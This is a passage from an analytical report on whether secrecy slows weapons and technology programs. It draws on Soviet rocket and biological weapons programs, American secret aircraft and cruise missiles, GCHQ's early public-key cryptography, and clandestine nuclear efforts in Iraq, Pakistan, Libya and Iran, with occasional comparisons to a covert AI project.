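Compartmentalization also did less harm than it might have because the first Soviet bomb needed little originality. From 1945, Kurchatov knew of a design that worked and could assign tasks from the center, like the person in the middle of Leavitt's wheel-shaped groups.

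### Rival rocket designers

Soviet rocket engineers worked in large organizations called design bureaus, whose chiefs fought each other for contracts. Asif Siddiqi's *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history of the Soviet space program, shows how much work the bureaus duplicated. In 1964 the government approved two lunar projects, each with its own giant rocket. Vladimir Chelomei's bureau was to send cosmonauts around the Moon, and Sergei Korolev's was to land them on it. Korolev had also quarreled with the leading engine designer, Valentin Glushko, over which fuels to use, so he turned to a maker of aircraft engines instead. His lunar rocket failed in all four test flights.

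The chief designers generally knew about each other's projects and lobbied against them, so secrecy is a poor explanation for this duplication. Rivalry caused similar waste in the United States, where the Army and the Air Force developed two similar missiles, Jupiter and Thor, in the 1950s while the press covered the programs. Soviet secrecy mainly kept outside experts and the public from questioning the duplicate spending.

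The government hid Korolev's name from the public until he died in January 1966. He wrote newspaper articles under a pseudonym and resented watching other people represent Soviet space science abroad. He still drove himself and his staff extremely hard, so anonymity doesn't seem to have caused the loss of motivation that Quist worried about. Unlike a junior engineer in his bureau, Korolev had the attention of the country's leaders, so his case doesn't show that anonymity was harmless for everyone.

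### A biological program behind a treaty

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program on November 25, 1969. The United States then destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own program at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. A British draft of the treaty had included on-site inspections and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both.

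According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), the Soviet biological weapons program stagnated in the late 1960s, and one of its scientists claimed that the military command had considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, gave it a new purpose. He wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West in genetic engineering, and he apparently thought the leaders would pay for weapons more readily than for medicine. He probably told them that the American military was likely to use the new methods too. Several scientists who knew the program said he had no personal interest in weapons research.

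Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in the expanded program, belonging to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian drug and vaccine organization. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and plants under civilian cover. Staff totals are much less certain. A reviewer of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, says the program employed as many as 65,000 people between 1928 and 1992, but not how many worked there at once or how many were scientists.

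Zilinskas writes that officials classified the biological program even more highly than the nuclear one, because the treaty was about to make it illegal. Full access required a special "F" clearance. When the leaders were deciding on the program's expansion, probably only a few people on the military's General Staff knew it existed, and even Biopreparat's managers never learned how such decisions were made. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that they therefore had to do the same.

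Despite compartmentalization, Biopreparat scientists learned a good deal about the program's plans and achievements from military scientists while they worked or relaxed together. People in a secret program can therefore know more than its rules permit.

By 1990 the Soviet biological weapons program had tested 13 agents along with systems to deliver them, according to Leitenberg. But its stocks still consisted of older, unmodified agents, even though the program had expanded in order to create new ones. Its delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska.

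### Why so many people achieved so little

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and her 2014 book with the same main title are the most detailed attempts to explain these results. She interviewed people who had worked in the Soviet and American programs. The book puts Soviet spending at about \$35 billion over sixty years and American spending at about \$700 million over 27 years. Dollar figures for a planned economy are rough, but even after correcting for a large error, Soviet spending would be far higher. Yet she argues that by the 1960s the two programs had made about the same progress, although the Soviet one had started some twenty years earlier.

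Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, so people at different stages of a project have to work together closely. Soviet officials avoided direct links between facilities so that each person would know as little as possible about the program. When one site passed its work to another, the people receiving it often struggled to reproduce it. She also found that advances at the better facilities did not spread to the rest.

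*Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*, Janne Nolan's 2015 review of the book, describes the effect on individual scientists. Many had little opportunity to talk even to colleagues in their own laboratory, and KGB officers reported on their progress. Some falsified results to protect themselves or their program, and others carried out orders they knew would fail. This is a severe case of the problem Kantrowitz described.

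When the Soviet government wanted a project to advance faster, it sometimes let the scientists communicate more openly, and their results improved. This is the best evidence that secrecy itself did some of the harm, because the planned economy and the political system stayed the same. But these priority projects may also have received better staff and more money, which could explain some of the improvement.

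According to Nolan, the American program was also too secretive in its early years and had similar problems, but later its scientists could talk regularly to each other and to academics. Philip Egert, reviewing the book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), notes that almost three decades of work still did not produce a weapon that suited American military doctrine. Low priority and poor coordination had held the program back, as had the difficulty of turning living organisms into reliable weapons, which an open Soviet program would also have faced.

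Jacques Hymans, a political scientist in the same discussion, asks how the Soviet program achieved anything if its organization was as bad as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists escape some of Moscow's interference. Iraqi scientists, in a much smaller program, could not avoid interference from Saddam Hussein. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says Soviet scientists did not have this freedom, because the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. She credits the successes to a few directors and politicians who managed to work around the system.

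Hymans raises the possibility, without offering evidence, that secrecy between laboratories can block foolish orders as well as good ideas. This possibility deserves attention because such orders were common in a country where politicians had once banned genetics.

### Secrecy, planning and terror

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley lists secrecy as one cause of the failures, along with political intrusion, fragmented projects, bad management, weak coordination and a deficient economy. She argues that these causes made each other worse, and she does not try to estimate how much each contributed to the losses. The timing of the failures helps a little in separating the causes.

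Stalin's terror did the biological weapons program the most damage in the late 1930s, when the police arrested many microbiologists, including the program's founder, and made some of them do research as prisoners. Stalin and then Khrushchev supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with false theories about heredity, until 1964, and biologists could not openly teach or practice genetics. Zilinskas thinks this is why most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology in the early 1970s. The purges and Lysenko could easily account for the loss of the program's twenty-year head start, so its first four decades are poor evidence of how much secrecy slowed it.

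The period after 1972 is better evidence of the effect of secrecy, because the mass terror was over, Lysenko had lost his power, the program had plenty of money, and the treaty had made secrecy more important than ever. The program's failure to replace its old stocks is what one would expect if secrecy did serious harm. But Soviet biologists had also started far behind the West in a very new field. American companies that could publish and recruit openly began selling the first genetically engineered drug, human insulin, in the early 1980s, about a decade after the key experiments. Making one protein for medical use was much easier than what the Soviet program was attempting, so scientists working openly might also have needed more than twenty years to do it.

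Fragmentation is the cause of delay that is hardest to attribute to secrecy. Officials kept facilities apart partly to hide the program, but Soviet ministries and their scientists also competed for authority and money, as the rocket designers did. Some of the barriers between facilities would therefore have existed even in an open program.

The Soviet atomic project had the same planned economy and strict secrecy as the biological program, and far more terror, since Beria was in charge and Stalin was alive. It still finished quickly, with a proven design, first call on the country's resources and a scientific leader who could see the whole problem. This is a reason not to blame the planned economy, secrecy or terror too heavily for the biological program's difficulties. Secrecy probably did more harm in the biological program because there was no existing solution to copy and many separate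 groups had to find one together.

This evidence is not enough to estimate $s$, the fractional delay from secrecy. The biological program never reached its main goal, so it has no completion date to compare, and the atomic project's date also reflects espionage, war damage and scarce uranium. Secrecy probably made an already inefficient biological program noticeably worse, but the evidence is too thin to say that it was the main cause of the program's problems.

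The testimony is also one-sided. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former program scientists and dozens of other sources for their 2012 history. The scientists who have spoken come from the civilian side, and Zilinskas warns that the larger and more important military side remains unknown to outsiders. If the military laboratories worked better than Biopreparat, the whole program wasted less than it seems. Former scientists may also prefer to blame the KGB for failures that were partly their own.

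### Ahead of a rival that had stopped

The program was wasteful, but it left the Soviet Union far ahead of the United States in biological weapons. The United States had destroyed its own and was not making more, which in effect made $D$, the restrained side's time, infinite. No slowdown from secrecy could therefore have put the Soviet Union behind. It would have been ahead even if it had only kept its old stocks and learned nothing new.

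The Soviet biological weapons program also benefited from earlier American work. Leitenberg writes that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American program before 1969, and that Soviet designers apparently copied details from reports the Pentagon had carelessly published. Ovchinnikov probably learned of the new genetics from his many contacts in the West.

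The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could catch a slow violator. According to FAS, American intelligence on the Soviet program was meager and often dubious in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s. The program's full extent remained hidden until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major laboratory, defected in 1989, more than seventeen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention. Even then, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 without getting the program closed. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program and repeatedly denied that it existed.

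Soviet officials also mistrusted the United States. Those who visited a former American weapons site in 1972 complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had added to the mistrust by using a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the American program was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that this deception did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. But it shows how hard it can be to convince a suspicious rival that a secret program has ended.

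Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the convention was still valuable because it forced weapons programs into hiding, which made them less productive. She adds that inspections would have disrupted them further. She is probably right that hiding slowed the programs, but Soviet leaders greatly expanded theirs just as the ban arrived, and the extra money and staff may well have outweighed the harm from hiding it.

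The Soviet lead in biological weapons mattered little to the balance of power. Most senior Soviet officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones much less important, and American officials gave up their biological weapons partly because they saw little military use for them. The United States could accept falling behind because it still had its nuclear arsenal. A country that stopped developing more capable AI might have no such substitute if a rival continued in secret.

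## American secret programs after 1945

During the Cold War, American engineers built several secret machines very quickly. The best known are the U-2 spy plane, the Corona spy satellite and Have Blue, the first stealth aircraft, which radar could hardly detect. Other secret programs were slow, and one never produced an aircraft.

| Program | Go-ahead | First success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 spy plane | November 1954 | First flight, August 1955 | 8 months |
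| | | First flight over the Soviet Union, July 1956 | 19 months |
| Have Blue stealth prototype | April 1976 | First flight, December 1977 | 19 months |
| Corona satellite | February 1958 | First film returned from orbit, August 1960 | 30 months |
| OXCART, the U-2's intended successor | August 1959 | First flight, April 1962 | 32 months |
| B-2 stealth bomber | October 1981 | First flight, July 1989 | 93 months |
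| Navy A-12 attack aircraft | January 1988 | None before cancellation in January 1991 | – |

These milestones are not equally hard to reach, since a prototype can fly years before it is useful. But the U-2 was photographing the Soviet Union nineteen months after its approval, so a program can move quickly under strict secrecy. Secrecy may still have slowed the U-2 compared with an open program.

### The U-2

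President Eisenhower approved the U-2 on November 24, 1954. Lockheed's chief engineer, Kelly Johnson, promised to have it flying in eight months and did so, according to *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). Smithsonian magazine's *That New Black Magic* puts the design team at about 50 engineers. Only 25 people worked at the CIA's project headquarters, according to *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51* (Richelson, 2013), and the first 20 aircraft cost about \$19 million against a contract price of \$22.5 million.

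Participants gave several reasons for the speed. Johnson kept his engineers within 50 feet of the assembly line, so they could fix most design problems in hours. The CIA told Lockheed what the aircraft had to do and left out the Air Force's detailed technical specifications. The agency could also spend money without the usual receipts. Its project manager, Richard Bissell, mailed a check for \$1.25 million to Johnson's home before anyone had signed the formal contract.

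Johnson also had a head start. He had offered the design to the Air Force that spring, but it had turned him down. The engine and the first cameras were modified from existing models, and the seat and control yoke came from a Second World War fighter.

The U-2 program had serious failures. The engine Johnson wanted was reserved for an Air Force aircraft, and the substitute kept cutting out above 57,000 feet until the better one arrived in the spring of 1956. Four U-2s crashed that year, killing three pilots.

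Secrecy also caused some problems. A separate contract for engines might have exposed the project, so the Air Force had to divert engines from its own orders. When Johnson asked an instrument maker for altimeters that worked up to 80,000 feet, almost twice the usual limit, CIA security officers had to invent a cover story about rocket planes. Staff commuted by air to a remote test site, and one of these flights crashed in November 1955, killing all 14 people aboard.

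The U-2's managers sometimes chose less secrecy to work faster. James Baker, who designed the plane's camera lenses, was also doing unclassified work for the Smithsonian Institution. A CIA official told him to design the lenses openly and leave all the documents unclassified, because special security measures would slow him down and attract attention. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, this worked very well.

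### Corona

Corona's thirty months also leave out earlier work that it relied on. Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019) traces American plans for a reconnaissance satellite back to studies in 1954 and an Air Force program approved in July 1956. The first success came 49 months after that approval. Bissell ran Corona with his deputy and others from the U-2 team, using a rocket and an upper stage that the Air Force was already developing.

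According to the NRO's *CORONA*, a history from the office that runs American spy satellites, twelve missions failed before a test vehicle without film worked. In April 1959, a capsule came down on the wrong side of the planet. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Corona Comes in From the Cold* recounts that two satellites missed their orbits in June because their engines were too weak, and that managers stopped launching to run tests after two more failures in August. The first successful photographic mission, in August 1960, covered 1.65 million square miles.

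Open rocket programs were failing at a similar rate to Corona, which suggests that secrecy did not cause its failures. Vanguard, the public American satellite program of the late 1950s, failed in eight of its eleven attempts to reach orbit. Corona's failures were also public, because the launches took place openly under the cover name Discoverer and only the cameras and the real purpose were secret.

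### Stealth

The most important idea in stealth came from open research. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier 2026) describes how engineers at the aircraft maker Northrop read translations of Soviet technical journals and found a theory by Pyotr Ufimtsev that let them calculate how edges scatter radar waves. Northrop's work on applying the theory to aircraft was unclassified, and the Air Force gave the results to Northrop's competitor Lockheed. Tight secrecy began in 1977, when the remaining work was mostly engineering. The Soviet military had access to the same theory but showed no interest in applying it to aircraft.

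Ben Rich, who succeeded Johnson as head of Lockheed's secret aircraft division, the Skunk Works, complained about the new rules in his memoir. According to *Book Summaries*, an unofficial digest of the memoir, the rules raised Have Blue's cost by 25 percent and nearly paralyzed the work. Nobody could be alone with a blueprint, so if one machinist went to the toilet, his partner had to lock up the drawing. *Development of the First Stealth Fighter* (Greenspun, 2016) quotes Rich as saying that to test the engines, the crew rolled the aircraft out after dark, hid it between two trucks and a sheet of canvas, and had to return it to the hangar before dawn.

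A 25 percent increase means security took a fifth of the total budget (0.25/1.25). That is twice the top of the range the Joint Security Commission reported for unacknowledged programs. On a fixed annual budget, the fractional delay $s$ would be 0.25. But Rich disliked the rules, and the blog Information Machine notes that his book exaggerates.

The project was small enough that when the machinists went on strike four months before the planned first flight, managers and engineers were able to finish the aircraft themselves, working twelve-hour days for two months. Both prototypes later crashed, but only after meeting the program's goals.

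### Secrecy, small teams and freedom from procurement rules

Secrecy alone can't explain how quickly the U-2 was developed, because its main competitor was secret too. Bell Aircraft won an Air Force contract for a high-altitude spy plane, the X-16, two months before Eisenhower approved the U-2. Bell did not expect to finish its prototype until the spring of 1956, well after the U-2's first flight. The X-16 was a more conventional military aircraft, with two engines and an armored cockpit. Johnson gained his lead by leaving out such features, which the CIA allowed.

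The U-2's fifty engineers needed few security compartments, but Northrop had to obtain clearances for thousands of B-2 bomber workers and convert a former car factory into a highly secure plant. Lockheed Martin Skunk Works told a federal commission on secrecy that failing to get people cleared was a particular problem because 90 percent of its work was classified. The B-2 was also much harder to build than Have Blue, and in 1981 an exercise against simulated Soviet air defenses led to a major redesign. Secrecy therefore explains only part of the difference between Have Blue's 19 months and the B-2's 93.

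Freedom from procurement rules is harder to separate from secrecy, because managers often got that freedom by keeping programs secret. Eisenhower wanted the U-2 kept away from the Defense Department's bureaucracy, and the CIA had its unusual spending powers because it ran secret operations. Johnson's rules for the Skunk Works, reproduced in *Kelly Johnson's Skunk Work Rules*, call for small staffs, daily cooperation with the customer and strict controls on outsiders' access. These controls keep out spies, but they can also keep out auditors and officials who want to add requirements.

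Freedom from ordinary procurement rules is a real benefit, but a government can grant it without secrecy. NASA helped pay for SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket under agreements outside its ordinary procurement rules, and later estimated that its traditional approach would have cost several times as much. The benefit also depends on how much the ordinary rules slow a program. Private AI companies don't follow military procurement rules, so escaping those rules would give a covert AI project little advantage over them.

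OXCART had all three advantages. It was secret, the CIA paid for it, and Johnson designed it at the Skunk Works. It still flew nearly a year late and did not carry out its first mission until 1967, mainly because an aircraft that cruised at three times the speed of sound needed new materials, engines and tools. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that it flew few operational missions before it was cancelled in 1968.

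### The Navy's A-12

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft unrelated to OXCART's A-12, is the usual example of secrecy hiding failure. In January 1988, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics signed a fixed-price contract worth about \$4.8 billion to develop it. In April 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney assured Congress that the program was going well. That June, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the price ceiling. Cheney canceled the program in January 1991, before any aircraft had flown.

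Restricted access reportedly kept the bad news from senior officials, because many of the people who would normally have checked the program's figures could not see them. But some people with access had predicted large overruns, and their warnings did not reach Cheney either. The lawyer Chester Paul Beach, who led the Navy's own inquiry, put much of the blame on pressure to report good news and said the problem was not unique to the Navy. Secrecy probably made the critics easier to ignore by limiting their number.

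The contractors later told the courts that the government had withheld stealth knowledge it had gained in earlier secret programs, and that this excused their failure. If they were right, two companies lost years to problems that others had already solved. In 2011, the Supreme Court held that the courts could not settle the claim without exposing military secrets, so nobody knows how much time the contractors lost this way. The Air Force had shared stealth research more freely in the early 1970s, when it was still giving one company's work to another.

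### Two cruise missiles

Cummings's *The double-edged sword of secrecy in military weapon development* compares the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile with the Air Force's more secret Conventional Air-Launched Cruise Missile. Both came out of the same joint program and had nearly the same mission. The Tomahawk became the American military's preferred weapon of this kind, and Cummings thinks managers of future programs should learn from its relative openness.

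The comparison is useful because the two missiles had so much in common, but it is better evidence of how secrecy affects adoption than of how it affects speed. Bomber crews fired 35 of the Air Force's conventional missiles on the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, five years after the Air Force began converting them from nuclear missiles. That was not slow, but the Navy fired nearly 300 Tomahawks in the same war. Secrecy may have held back the Air Force missile, because commanders can't ask for a weapon they have never heard of. But the Navy could also launch Tomahawks from many ships and submarines, while the Air Force had only as many conventional missiles as it converted from nuclear ones.

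### An unused discovery at GCHQ

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, made a major discovery in secret and then did very little with it. In 1970, James Ellis, a GCHQ engineer, showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In this approach, now called public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps private a second key that decrypts it. Ellis could not find a practical way to do this. In November 1973, a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, and Cocks solved it in an evening. Malcolm Williamson found a related method a few months later.

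Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same general idea in November 1976. By the following spring, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found essentially the method that Cocks had used. Researchers working in secret therefore took nearly four years to get from the idea to a practical method of encryption, while those working openly took about five months. One case can't show that secrecy caused the difference, and the open researchers may have been lucky. But Cocks solved the problem quickly, which suggests that GCHQ lost most of those years because the right person had not heard about it.

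GCHQ had practical reasons not to use its discovery of public-key cryptography. Computers in the 1970s were slow, and armies could send their keys by courier. The idea was most useful to strangers who wanted to do business over computer networks, and few such networks existed. Outside researchers developed digital signatures and commercial products, and public-key methods became common on the internet in the 1990s. GCHQ revealed its earlier work only in 1997. The agency was not slow to make the discovery, and its secrecy mostly hurt people outside it, who had to make the discovery again.

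### Why the successes are famous

Governments are more willing to declassify successes than embarrassments, and readers would rather hear about successes. *Kelly Johnson, Skunk Works And The Days When America Did The Biggest* (Dean, 2026) is a recent example of popular writing that celebrates the Skunk Works. Far fewer people have heard of Genetrix, an Air Force project that sent 516 camera balloons toward the Soviet Union and China in early 1956. Pedlow and Welzenbach report that only 34 of them returned useful photographs. The project became public partly because the Soviet government collected fallen balloons and displayed them in Moscow.

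This selection can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 out of 100 secret programs are fast, and that the government eventually publicizes half of the fast ones but only a tenth of the others. Historians would then know of 10 fast programs and 8 slow ones, and would conclude that more than half of secret programs are fast, when the true share is one in five.

Clumsy programs may be overrepresented among the covert programs that have been exposed. Very large American failures also tend to become public, because Congress asks where the money went and contractors sue, as they did over the A-12. The programs most likely to remain secret are the ordinary ones that finished a year or two late, and those would be the best guide to how much secrecy usually slows the work.

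## Clandestine nuclear programs in Iraq, Libya, Pakistan and Iran

A clandestine proliferator is a state that secretly pursues a prohibited weapon. Such states are more like a government breaking a restraint deal than the CIA or Lockheed were, because they had to hide from inspectors as well as spies. Iraq, Libya and Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Pakistan never joined, but it hid its program because foreign governments would have tried to stop it.

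Like the Manhattan Project, these states could use either plutonium or enriched uranium. All four eventually worked on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin it as a gas at very high speed.

| | Iraq | Pakistan | Libya | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the secret effort | 1981 | 1972 | Early 1980s | Mid-1980s |
| Staff | About 7,000 scientists and technicians | Thousands | Few specialists | Not known |
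| Money | \$5 to \$10 billion | No reliable total | Perhaps \$100 million or more for centrifuge technology | Not known |
| Main foreign help | German centrifuge experts, equipment from several countries | Stolen European designs, European parts, China | Pakistani supply network | Pakistani supply network |
| Exposure | 1991 | By 1979 | 2003 | 2002 and 2009 |
| Result | A few grams of weapon-usable uranium | Bomb by the mid-1980s, tests in 1998 | No enriched uranium | Near-weapon-grade uranium, no known bomb |

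The figures for staff and spending are rough for all four programs. Iraq's are the most reliable only because inspectors could search its sites and question its scientists after it lost a war.

### Iraq before and after the strike on Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on June 7, 1981, before it started operating.

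Saddam Hussein had publicly called the purchase a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon, but his scientists had made little progress toward one. USC Dornsife quotes the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed several of them, describing the effort before the strike as "both directionless and disorganized". Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, told Ynet that he and his colleagues had been "only dabbling" in simple calculations. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer says Iraq wanted to use Osirak to gain experience for a later reactor hidden from inspectors, and did not intend to make plutonium for a bomb at Osirak itself.

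Iraq's program then grew from 400 scientists and \$400 million to 7,000 scientists and \$10 billion, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* gives similar figures. David Kay, who led some of the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, counted about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. The first estimate of the program's value was \$5 billion, and later analysts doubled it. Probably only a few hundred of these people had knowledge that Iraq could not easily replace.

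The program also became secret. Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, whom he had imprisoned on suspicion of helping the opposition, and eventually put him in charge. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the treaty, so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the program continued elsewhere. Soviet intelligence officers taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings.

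Iraq turned from plutonium to uranium because it had lost its reactor and needed to hide the work. According to FAS, it also tried to rely less on foreign suppliers. It worked on magnetic separation, centrifuges and two chemical methods. Oak Ridge had used the magnetic method during the Second World War, but the United States abandoned it soon afterwards and declassified the details. The method was slow and used a great deal of electricity, but Iraq could attempt it with less outside help.

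Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, concludes that the strike on Osirak led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it onto a harder and slower route. Despite "gross inefficiencies", she writes, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability ten years later. More staff, more money and a clear order from Saddam sped the work up, while the harder route and the need to hide slowed it down. The added resources and the order probably mattered more, because the earlier program had been drifting and had no likely completion date to push back.

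Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter describes, thinks the strike on Osirak delayed Iraq's nuclear program by closing off the plutonium route and leaving Iraq with enrichment problems it couldn't solve. Reiter replies that Osirak would have been a poor source of plutonium. Tamsett assumed it could make 25 kilograms a year, but French experts estimated about four and the CIA about one. The US Congressional Research Service thought Iraq would most likely have needed 10 to 30 years to collect enough plutonium for one weapon, even if it had evaded every inspection. French technicians were also at the reactor every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

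Reiter's reply is convincing about the reactor, though Iraq might eventually have started a secret plant even without the strike. It also shows why the definition of the slowdown from secrecy is hard to apply here. Iraq could never have run an open bomb program with the same resources and no interference. If it had worked openly, it would have faced inspectors and a French veto over the fuel. Secrecy slowed the engineers, but it let them avoid this much bigger obstacle.

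Estimates of how close Iraq came vary. According to Reiter, it had one working centrifuge in August 1990 and planned to build 1,000. That year, Jafar expected them to be ready by 1993 or 1994. The former inspector David Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. Iraq's own schedule was slower, with a group of 500 centrifuges due to start operating in early 1996, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*. The profile also reports that an IAEA team thought Iraq would probably have carried out its plans once it had mastered one difficult manufacturing step. These dates imply that Iraq would have had enough uranium for a bomb 12 to 15 years after the strike. Reiter adds that Iraqi scientists still had serious problems with the weapon itself in 1991, so "threshold" may overstate how close Iraq was.

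The inspectors who arrived in 1991 found a far larger program than outsiders had expected. The IAEA had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center while secret work went on in nearby buildings that it did not inspect. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash effort to use the enriched reactor fuel under IAEA supervision, but the war interrupted it. Even with access to the whole country, inspectors learned some of the most important facts only in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected and Iraq handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents.

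Secrecy was only one cause of the inefficiency. In CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of her later book, Braut-Hegghammer argues that Saddam had split the Iraqi state into competing parts to protect his own power, which made it hard for him to supervise the scientists. In a talk summarized by VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, she said that he never made the bomb his top priority. Some of the testimony is also doubtful. Khidhir Hamza has provided much of the detail about the program before 1991, but Albright, who had once written an article with him, says he exaggerated his experiences.

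### Pakistan

President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto decided to seek a bomb in January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war with India. Pakistan already had some nuclear expertise, because the United States had trained 37 of its nuclear scientists between 1955 and 1965.

Part of Pakistan's first plan was public. In 1976, the country signed a contract for a French-supplied plant that would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, with IAEA inspections. France backed out two years later under American pressure.

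Pakistan's secret route worked better. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. He returned home at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and knowledge of the industry. In July 1976, the government gave him his own laboratory, independent of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission. The laboratory bought many parts from European companies and first enriched uranium in 1978. The commission tested a bomb design without nuclear material in 1983, and China reportedly supplied a proven design and some enriched uranium. Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon by the mid-1980s, about 12 to 15 years after Bhutto's decision to build one and eight to ten years after Khan's laboratory opened.

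Secrecy and rivalry both led to duplicated work in Pakistan. In *Eating Grass* (2012), a history of the country's nuclear program, the retired brigadier Feroz Hassan Khan describes a long feud between Khan Research Laboratories and the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which each developed a weapon design. As in the Manhattan Project, the duplication probably raised spending more than it delayed the program.

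Pakistan's success is weaker evidence than it appears that a state can build a bomb in secret. Western governments and journalists knew about the enrichment plant at Kahuta by 1979, and the United States cut off aid that April. But Washington needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and American aid resumed in the early 1980s and continued until 1990. For most of those years, Pakistan's program was therefore classified rather than covert, although Pakistan still denied its purpose.

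Foreign governments could have done much more to slow Pakistan after 1979. They tightened export controls, but Khan's laboratory already had the designs, a trained staff and much of the equipment it needed.

### Libya

Khan later sold the same technology to other countries through a network of middlemen. Libya had first tried to develop centrifuges with the help of a foreign expert, reportedly a former employee of a German firm, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*. He worked in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992, but the effort never produced a working centrifuge.

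The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes what Libya bought from Khan's network. Khan offered Libya his centrifuges in January 1984, but a senior Libyan official thought the science and industry were too demanding, and Libya declined. Libya reached an agreement with the network by 1991, then felt it had overpaid for the information it received. The Los Angeles Times (2008) reports that equipment from this deal sat in a Dubai warehouse because of a United Nations embargo. After Libya renewed contact in 1995, the network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for about 200 more.

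Libya had successfully run a single one of these centrifuges by October 2000, about three years after they arrived. Its engineers then began installing groups of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges, but had finished none of them by April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment to another location for security reasons. This move is one of the few points in the Libyan record where concealment clearly interrupted the work, although the IAEA does not estimate the time lost.

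By then Libya had ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced type. Large shipments began arriving in December 2002 through a supply chain that reached 13 countries, but the shipments included none of the rotating parts. Libya had also bought a modular uranium-processing plant from a Japanese company in 1986 but never operated it. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network supplied Libya with documents on making a nuclear weapon. The IAEA found no sign that anyone in Libya had worked on them, and concluded that the country lacked the ability to design or make the weapon's parts.

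Libya's main problem was that it had bought equipment but lacked the people to run it. In a summary at CISAC, Braut-Hegghammer blames Muammar Gaddafi, who dismantled government institutions to create a "stateless state", which left few organizations competent to do the work. Sanctions also contributed. Albright told the Los Angeles Times that when Gaddafi gave up the program, Khan's network was ready to send experts, so Libya might eventually have hired some of the skilled people it lacked.

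Gaddafi announced the end of Libya's nuclear program in December 2003, after secret talks with Britain and the United States and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Libya had kept much of the program hidden for about twenty years. Jon Wolfsthal, an American nuclear expert, told the Los Angeles Times (2004) that he was shocked by how long it had lasted. Even after Libya opened its sites, its account was incomplete. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History* notes that Libya's contact with Khan's network had begun about ten years earlier than the country first admitted.

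### Iran

Iran began secret work on centrifuges in the mid-1980s and bought designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987. It later told the IAEA that it did not test a centrifuge with uranium until 1999.

Around the same time, Iran organized its research on the weapon itself into a program called the AMAD Plan, under the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Documents that Israeli agents took from Tehran in 2018 describe a plan for five warheads. Iran says it has never sought a bomb and has called the documents forgeries. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the IAEA found that there had been a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, but thought the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills.

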